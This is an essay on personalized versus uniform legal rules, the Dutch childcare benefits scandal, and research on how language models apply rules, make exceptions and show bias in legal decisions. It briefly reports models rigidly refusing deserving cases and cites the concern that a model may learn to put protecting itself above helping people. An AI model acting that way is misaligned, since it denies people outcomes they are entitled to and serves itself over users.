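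The speed limits show that personal rules don't have to serve a utilitarian aim. The third row of the table comes closest to a utilitarian rule, because it minimizes total travel time for a given number of injuries. The second row equalizes the risk that each driver imposes on others, even though this takes three minutes longer. Lawmakers could prefer it because they think nobody is entitled to endanger others more than anyone else does. Finland's fines are plausibly meant to make the same offense hurt rich and poor equally, which is also a different aim from increasing total welfare.

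Eidenmueller is right, though, that precision can't justify an aim. Lawmakers who ask only for "safe roads" haven't chosen between the two rows, so a programmer would choose for them. Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, adds that lawmakers can't settle their aims and how to weigh them in advance, because people revise their aims as they work out how to achieve them. Lawmakers who saw a limit of 71 mph next to a school might realize that they also care about the greatest danger any single car poses, and could then correct the algorithm. But they would have to notice the problem first, and each driver passing the school would see only one of the limits.

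Eidenmueller wants states to focus on controlling the "wild" personalization that powerful companies already practice. That priority is sensible because a shopper has no vote on how a company sets her price.

### Can people with different rules protest together?

When a town sets a 20 mph limit on a main road, everyone who thinks it absurd can sign the same petition. With personal limits, each driver has a different complaint. A minority driver with a limit of 41 mph can't easily tell whether it reflects her driving or where she lives, because hardly anyone else has her combination of features. Stremitzer (2024), in *The Political Economy of Personalized Law*, argues that uniform rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personal rules undercut legal activism. Uniform rules protect minorities partly because a harsh rule also annoys people with influence, who may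 get it changed for everyone. Stremitzer also worries that bad personal laws would be hard to get rid of and could degenerate into a social credit system.

Defenders of personal rules could reply that the government would hold every limit in one database, where an auditor could compare groups much more thoroughly than drivers can. People can also protest together against a formula that treats them differently, as English pupils did over their exam grades in 2020. Those results all came out on one morning, so pupils could see at once that they shared a grievance, but personal speed limits would change for one driver at a time. To keep such protest possible, a government would at least have to publish its formula and the average limit for each group.

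### Gaming the data and penalizing skill

People also change their behavior to get better treatment. *To Thine Own Self Be True?* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, 2021) discusses the incentive problems this creates for personalized law. For instance, if a health service always treats the sickest patients first, a man may drink to move up the queue, harming himself and everyone he overtakes. A driver could lend her car to a careful sister for a month to raise her own speed limit.

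Ben-Shahar and Porat devote a chapter of their book to manipulation. Their possible remedies include basing rules on traits that people can't change, or on many traits at once. Both make cheating harder, but a rule based on fixed traits gives people no way to earn better treatment, and one based on many traits is hard to plan around.

Personal rules can also discourage honest improvement. In another of Ben-Shahar and Porat's examples, skilled people can take each level of care at a third of what it costs the unskilled. Courts would then require high care from the skilled, at a cost of $13, and low care from the unskilled, at a cost of $9. If an unskilled driver took lessons, the total cost of care and accidents would fall by $16, but she would pay $4 more for care. Under a uniform standard of medium care, her cost of care would fall from $24 to $8, giving her a good reason to take the lessons.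 Ben-Shahar and Porat concede that personal standards based on skill destroy the incentive to acquire it. Courts could hold each person to the skill they ought to have acquired, but would need to know how easily each person learns.

Standards based on riskiness have the opposite effect. A risky driver who becomes safe can switch from high care to low care and save $20, which is more than the $12 society gains. Under a uniform standard she would save nothing. So the objection about skill doesn't apply to personal speed limits that reward safer driving, though it does apply to a rule that makes only technically able drivers install complicated safety equipment.

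### Better rules for everyone

Endicott finds two proposals in Ben-Shahar and Porat's book. He rejects "radical personalisation", in which each person has their own law, but accepts general rules that take more of the relevant facts into account. A parking fine that is 2.5 times higher for drivers in the upper income band is still a general rule. The British income tax, which allows for marriage, pension contributions and gifts to charity, is also a general rule. Endicott considers this tax so much better than charging everyone the same amount that it is worth the huge cost of running it.

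The formula v = 50 / √k is also the same for everyone, as is any algorithm that the state applies to the whole population, so the boundary is less sharp than it looks. The formula differs from a fine with two income bands because a driver can look up her income band and dispute it, but can't work out her own k. The state could instead publish three limits, one for new drivers, one for people with ten years free of crashes and one for everyone else. Drivers could then plan, compare their treatment and see how to earn a higher limit, and retraining a model wouldn't change anyone's limit. The bands would put some people in the wrong place, including errors that a larger model would have avoided, but this seems acceptable for a rule that people can understand.

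### What a rule without proportion did to Dutch parents

General rules can also be much too blunt. Coglianese notes in *Moving Toward Personalized Law* that they spare officials from deciding each case individually but can produce perverse outcomes. Between 2011 and 2019, for example, the Dutch tax office made many parents repay whole years of childcare benefit because of small gaps in their records.

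*Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes the scheme. Parents paid a registered nursery or childminder, and the tax office covered part of the cost, depending on their income. The office paid in advance, based on the parents' own estimates and with little checking. Parents later had to prove that they had paid their share.

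Under Article 26 of the benefits act, a parent who had received too much owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The tax office took an "all or nothing" approach to that amount, so parents who couldn't document all the hours and payments lost the whole year's benefit, even if they had acted in good faith.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000 of it, and the parents could prove all but €115 of the payments. If the office had reduced the benefit in proportion, they would have owed about €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would have owed €10,000, and the office could go back five years. The €115 figure comes from a real case. The Dutch tax news service Nextens reported that the office refused one year's benefit, citing a difference of that size, before a court ordered it to pay.

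The government's advisers had warned against passing the law without a hardship clause, which would let officials make exceptions. The Council for the Judiciary had replied that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament passed a clause that covered only the effects of the limit on a family's assets, so it didn't help parents with incomplete records.

The office used scoring software to help decide whom to check. A model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and flagged suspicious ones, using citizenship as one indicator. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the system relied on discriminatory data and had violated EU data protection law.

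The model did not create the all-or-nothing rule, though. If the office had checked files at random, the family with the €115 gap would still have owed €10,000. A proportionate rule would have cost that family €96, but the selection would still have been discriminatory. The scheme wasn't even consistent, since parents with the same gap could keep or lose everything depending on whether the model had flagged them.

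Officials also judged people by their group without software. An anti-fraud team investigating a childminding agency assumed that 80% of benefit recipients were "bad". The office stopped payments to whole groups of parents, and the investigation found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019, the authorities deemed 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence. In 94% of these cases the label was unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded their reason or had not told the parents what it was.

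### How the Dutch courts changed course

Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed to the judicial division of the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest court for such cases. From 2011 the division accepted the all-or-nothing approach. Its president, Van Ettekoven, later said the judges had regarded the law as mandatory, with no room for proportionality. He attributed this to the wording of the law and to the abuse of benefits at the time.

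On October 23, 2019, the court reversed its position in two judgments. One adopted a proportionate reading of the right to benefit. The other, on which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) commented, required the tax office to weigh the interests at stake when it reclaimed money. The judges said that many cases over the years had shown them how serious the financial consequences were. The wording of Article 26 had not changed, which suggests that the law had never required the court to be so strict.

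In the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a report on its own conduct, the court apologized for keeping to the strict approach too long. It said that a uniform reading had served equality and legal certainty but had prevented proportionate results when parents' mistakes were small. It still thinks judges need settled lines of case law, but it now advises them to decide case by case until they have seen enough of the variety of cases, and to leave room for a just result in each one.

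The affair partly supports Stremitzer's argument. A shared rule makes joint protest easier only if the people under it can find each other. The parents had the same grievance, so lawyers, journalists and members of parliament could eventually show a pattern, but that took eight years. Parents could complain only through a telephone call center, and from 2013 staff apparently had instructions not to help them.

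The affair is a weaker argument for personal rules. The rule "repay the part you can't account for" is as general as "repay everything", and it would have spared most families who had made small mistakes. It would not have helped an honest parent whose childminder kept no records, because she would have had no evidence to show. Someone has to consider her circumstances individually, as the British ban on over-rigid policies would require.

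In 2020 the Dutch parliament widened the hardship clause and created a legal basis for compensation. The government apologized and resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the legislature, the tax office and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The authorities also extended compensation to people they had treated wrongly over housing and healthcare benefits.

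The 2019 judgments have had a lasting influence. Groen, Huisman and Jak, in a text finished in October 2025, describe them as part of a turn in Dutch administrative law. Other changes have been slower. The civil liberties network Liberties (2025) reported "some progress" on systemic problems like those in the childcare affair, but little or none on fair access to justice.

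## Do language models apply rules evenly, and do they make exceptions?

The highest Dutch court for benefit cases first interpreted the law strictly, then later interpreted the same wording proportionately. A language model deciding those cases might have applied the strict interpretation to every family, or its answers might have varied from case to case for no good reason. Researchers have tested models for both tendencies, usually on invented or simplified court cases and often comparing them with human judges.

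### How consistent are human judges?

People who make decisions are often less consistent than they think, as the insurer's noise audit showed. Kahneman and his co-authors also describe a 1981 audit in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges all agreed on prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by almost four years on average.

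Real cases are harder to compare because no two are identical. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, and demanding a secured bond. Outcomes in two similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates decided them.

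Cases that look similar in the data may differ in ways that matter, so the 76% figure doesn't show that the magistrates were arbitrary in the other 24% of comparisons. In one pair of family assault cases with similar recorded features, one man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their baby. Only the first got a personal bond. But if the magistrates receive similar mixes of cases, hidden differences like these should affect the 76% and 55% figures about equally, so the gap between them is good evidence that the outcome depends on which magistrate decides.

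Manchanda and colleagues also tried to write down each magistrate's personal rule as a short series of yes-or-no questions. They first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good models could predict. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such a rule matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions, though 85% of those is only about 70% of the total. They read the records for 100 of the removed cases and found form errors, charges in other counties, and details that the magistrate knew but the database left out, so some of the decisions that looked like noise were individualized.

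The rules also differed between magistrates. Age mattered to all 21, and being African American was among the more important features for 12. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases. A court that replaced all 21 with one language model would remove these differences, but the model's rule might be no better than theirs.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

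The best-known comparison of a language model with judges reuses an experiment from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), which gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The judges received different versions of the file, in which an earlier decision either supported the lower court's ruling or weighed against it. The defendant was also either sympathetic or unsympathetic, for legally irrelevant reasons.

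The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent was weak by design, and with about eight judges for each version of the file, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had decided similarly, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several changes to the instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it "a formalist judge", meaning one that decides by the stated law alone.

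The finding that a defendant's likeable character didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions doesn't show how the model would treat Ruth's letter. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant to the appeal, so the law required ignoring it. Ruth's letter from the hospital is relevant because it explains her two missed payments, which changes what they show.

In a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. Some had to apply an old rule, which selects the law of the place of the accident, and others a modern standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. In a summary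 of the study, Spamann and Klerman (2023) note that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to follow the old rule, so evidently people as well as machines can turn a standard into a rule.

Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. The human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

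"Correct" here means following the law as the experimenters read it. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from that reading of a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. But that defense is hard to apply to these judges. If their departures were motivated by mercy, they should have helped the more sympathetic party more often, and Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy had swayed the judges.

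The models did clearly better on this question, but it is a technical question with an established answer. Both human experiments were also published before the models' training ended, so the training data may have included the cases or discussions of them.

### Law or justice, as instructed

Testing whether models make exceptions requires cases where the rule and fairness lead to different answers. Katz and Zamir (2026) report six such experiments in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, comprising about 50,000 decisions on short written cases. They compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

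People tended to weigh law and justice against each other, while the models mostly followed whichever one the instructions named. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and the reasons they gave, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

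Based on these findings, if a lender tells such a model to apply its rule against two missed payments, the model would probably refuse Ruth, even with the hospital letter in the file. If the lender tells it to do what is fair, it may approve her but also give the rule little weight for everyone else. The lender probably wants an officer who treats the rule as a strong reason and still recognizes the rare case that outweighs it.

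Contracts show a similar pattern. *AI and the Law*, a summary of research on AI and legal judgment, reports that people sometimes waive their contractual rights, or even share a loss, when the other side faces real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct. Its moral judgment is more troubling than its failure to share losses, because a model that identified the unfairness could at least point it out to a person.

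All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested newer ones on 128 real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers had written up the court's judgment and two alternatives. One alternative applied the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and the other relied on grounds that the law or the record did not support. Tu and colleagues then checked which of the three judgments was closest to each model's outcome.

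| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the bare statute | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models at the top came closest to the court's judgment in 84% to 94% of cases. In 39 of their 53 misses, they leaned towards the bare statute. The three models at the bottom, whose weights anyone can download, erred more often in the other direction. So formalism is still the more common kind of error in the newer commercial models, but it is no longer typical of their decisions. Each of the four had only 8 to 20 misses, so their ranking means little, and Gemini's lean towards the statute could be due to chance.

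The comparison with Katz and Zamir is loose because Tu and colleagues gave every model comparable precedents and asked for a complete judgment, whereas Katz and Zamir set law and justice directly against each other. A model that matches a court's decision may also still be unfair, since the court itself may have been too strict. The cases were real and publicized, so a model may have recognized some of them even though Tu and colleagues had changed the names.

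A model's rigidity also seems to depend partly on the information it is given. Tu and colleagues built a system in which separate agents first establish each element of the offense. Another agent then decides the case, with notes on how courts have treated similar circumstances. This system raised the number of Qwen's decisions that matched the court's from 70 to 109. When they removed the notes, its errors shifted back towards applying the statute alone.

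### Repeating an answer is the easy part

Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. Low noise can mean that a model answers the same way when it reads the same file twice, or that it answers the same way for two files that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the pages. The second ability is much closer to treating like cases alike, because real applicants never submit identical files.

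Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested the second ability directly. They took six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, and varied the order of the parts. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each gave 720 ratings of the defendant's guilt on a scale from 1 to 10. In about half the trials, the model also rated guilt after reading only the first part. Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople had done the same task in a previous study.

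| Rater | Earlier rating as well? | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating part came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in the other two. Giving an earlier rating also raised GPT-4o's final rating, whichever part came first, even though the earlier rating added no information about the case.

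Reducing the randomness in the models' answers did not help. Bessis and colleagues reran the test with the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, lowered from 1 to 0.2. The average ratings for each version of each case were almost the same, with correlations between the two runs of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. Even if a lender lowered the temperature until Ruth got the same answer every time, that answer might still depend on whether her hospital letter came before or after the list of missed payments.

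Better instructions didn't reliably reduce the order effect either. Telling the model to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect in GPT-4o by about 0.3 points but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by about 0.4 points. Running each file in both orders and averaging the ratings would cancel the effect, but a file with ten documents has more than three million possible orders. Averaging over order also wouldn't address other irrelevant factors that could affect a rating.

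Irrelevant text in a prompt can change a model's answer. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes an experiment by a researcher named Chen in which telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer to an unrelated question about tomatoes. Chen also warned that a commercial model may answer the same question differently a few months later. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) examines proposals to let models settle the meaning of contracts and statutes, and concludes that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

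Facts about the people in a case can have a similar influence. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models from 2025, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for two human biases. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which a favorable impression of someone in one respect affects unrelated judgments about them, but more prone to think better of someone's character because that person had been wronged.

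Evidence on race, sex and age comes mainly from older models. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 2 make yes-or-no decisions in 70 situations, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the person's age, sex and race. Claude 2 tended to favor women and non-white people and to disfavor older people. Reminding it that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced the gaps. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several models statements by imaginary defendants, some in African American English and some in standard American English. The models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death, although the text didn't mention race.

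The two results differ, and newer models may behave differently. Together, the results suggest that a test that states a person's race can miss a bias that appears when the model has to infer it. A lender that checks its model only by changing "white" to "Black" on the form could miss this bias.

A model that refused every applicant would pass all of these tests and still be useless. Its answer would stay the same across repeated runs and regardless of page order, stray sentences or race, much like that of Fleisher's college that rejects everyone. A useful test therefore also includes changing a fact that ought to matter, such as whether Ruth was in hospital, and checking that the answer changes. *AI and the Law* proposes judging AI legal decisions on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, and sensitivity is easy to forget when a model seems very consistent.

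### When a standard becomes a number

Standards such as "reasonable" allow different answers, and people do answer differently. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six companies 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. Each model got the questions 20 times. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about half of their 500 human participants. The other participants were asked what would be ideal instead.

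The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but usually varied less. For a landlord's notice, nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half were exactly $50, whereas people's answers typically differed from their median by about $75. Patel and colleagues conclude that models occasionally treat a variable standard as a fixed rule.

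That conclusion needs some qualification, because many American states set 24 hours as the minimum notice and the models may have known the law better than the participants. The questions also described no circumstances, so they didn't test whether the models would make exceptions. A sensible landlord might give 24 hours' notice to repair a shelf but none when water is pouring through the ceiling. And on a few questions, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the models varied more than people did.

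The models' median answer was sometimes far from people's. The median model allowed 90 days of immigrant detention, while the median person allowed 10. The models allowed 12 weeks before a criminal trial, compared with 6 for people, and would let an employer bar a former worker from joining a competitor for 12 months, compared with 6 for people. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were somewhat closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other participants. The differences between groups were small, but if one model set the standard everywhere, they would skew decisions in the same direction.

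Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found that models can agree with each other because they miss one side of a real dispute between examiners. Three Thai examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to bar exam questions, using the same official grading rules. The rules were clear for ten of the answers, and the examiners and models agreed well on those. The other five answers were to a question for which the rules didn't say how to grade an answer that reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

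On those disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models graded in or near the generous range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. As a result, three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, looked much more reliable than the examiners. Agreement across all 15 answers was 0.77 among the three models and 0.36 among the examiners, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But that difference came entirely from one question, which the strict examiner read in a defensible way that the models never adopted.

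A candidate might reasonably prefer the models, since they would at least grade everyone's omission alike. But if a law school consulted all 26 and 22 agreed, it would be wrong to treat those as 22 independent opinions. Models learn in similar ways from overlapping text, so they may share a mistake as easily as a good judgment.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) likewise concludes that "reliability is not validity" when models grade legal reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three models agreed with each other about how comprehensive the answers were far more than three human annotators did (0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus. However, the annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict, so even an excellent grader's scores might have correlated weakly with their consensus.

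Models also do not always agree on what a rule means. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine translations of EU legal provisions into formal logic by language models. The models split about evenly on whether the EU's AI Act forbids police to use a system that sorts people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators disagree about it too. Software built from any one of the translations would apply its version of the ban with perfect consistency. But as Burton said of rules in general, someone has to decide what the words cover before anyone can deduce anything from them. Here a model made that decision when it wrote the translation, and a police force that bought the software might not know there had been a choice.

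### Why closeness to the average judge proves little

Sentencing has no established correct answers, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used judges' sentences as its benchmark. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The study suggests that, with suitable prompts, models can sentence more accurately than judges.

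The first finding matters in its own right, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. The claim about accuracy is much weaker, because a model can be closer than the judges to their average without being closer to the right sentence. Suppose five judges propose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, an average of 8, and a model proposes 8.5. The judges' proposals differ from that average by a mean of 2.4 years, and the model's differs by half a year. The model is more accurate if the right sentence is 8 years, but if it is 5 years, the judges miss it by an average of 3.4 years and the model misses it by 3.5.

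The study acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown, and argues that a model closer to the judges' average is closer to any plausible correct sentence. The example shows that this doesn't follow. As with Fleisher's arbiters, averaging preserves any error the judges share, such as punishing some crime too severely. A model trained on their past sentences would probably reproduce that error.

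The test also favors sentences close to the judges' average, so a program that ignored the case file and printed that average would get a perfect score. Two cases can't show whether a model would give a lower sentence to a defendant like Sandra Lockett, who waited in the car and had not intended to kill. Researchers would have to change one mitigating fact at a time and compare how much the models' and the judges' sentences changed.

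### Is formalism a virtue in a machine?

The war-crimes result shows either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom", according to a Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The column suggests that these may be the same thing.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, thinks that textualists, who hold that judges should apply a law's text as written, have to welcome AI judges. He imagines a new democracy in which elected legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also use the model to find out in advance how it would rule, which is an advantage. Owen could ask whether he would lose his loan if he missed a third payment, and get the answer from the same system that would later decide.

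The judges' behavior in the war-crimes experiment provides another argument for formalism. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, which seems to have driven their decisions. An appeal court can't review an exception that nobody admits to making, and the next defendant can't ask for the same treatment. The argument is weaker when judges explain their exceptions. If a judge wrote "I am reducing this sentence because he was nineteen", other nineteen-year-olds could ask for the same reduction.

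Posner is sceptical of AI judges. In his 2026 lecture at the university, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that models learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions, which leaves out much of what drives decisions. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what really produced its decisions. The judges' silence about the defendant suggests that people have the same problem, so this objection gives little reason to prefer either human or AI judges.

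The Dutch childcare cases suggest a better objection. The judges there changed their reading after years of seeing what it did to families. A model that takes each file separately could have ordered full repayment in 30,000 cases, each time correctly on the strict reading, with nothing carried over between cases that might lead it to reconsider. Such a model seems better suited to spreading a reform than to starting one. GPT-4o followed precedent closely in the war-crimes appeal, and if a human court had announced a proportionate reading, a model like that might have applied it to every family from the next day.

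The choice may also change what people expect of courts. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* predicts that AI adjudication will both encourage and benefit from a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, to "codified justice". Cheap, consistent decisions could make people less tolerant of a judge who departs from the rule, even when the judge is right to do so. This is a forecast, but risk scores and sentencing grids had started a similar shift before language models existed.

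### What developers tell their models

The documents that developers publish about how their models should behave give some idea of whether the developers intend formalism. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to rules partly because a model trained to follow a rule even when doing so doesn't help the user may learn more generally to put protecting itself above helping people.

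OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who gave an instruction. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the company deploying the model, then the user's. Defaults that companies and users can change come last. The model is meant to consider both the purpose and the wording of an instruction.

Under either document, a lender's own instructions would largely determine how strictly a model applied the rule about missed payments. This fits Katz and Zamir's finding that models follow law or justice as instructed, but it doesn't explain why they fail to balance the two. Claude Sonnet 4 came out before Anthropic published the current constitution. Claude Sonnet 5, which Tu and colleagues tested in 2026, erred towards the bare statute more often than the other three commercial models, despite Anthropic's stated preference for judgment. The difference is too small to prove much, but it suggests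 that a preference in a published document is poor evidence of how a model will handle a court file.

Because many people send a model similar messages, the constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. In Ruth's case, the model would choose a policy for everyone who sends a letter like hers. If 950 of 1,000 such letters are honest, accepting them might be sensible for a small loan, but for a large one the lender might want the hospital to confirm the dates. If the model accepted the letters, Ruth and other patients like her would get an exception, but so would some people who had forged their letters.
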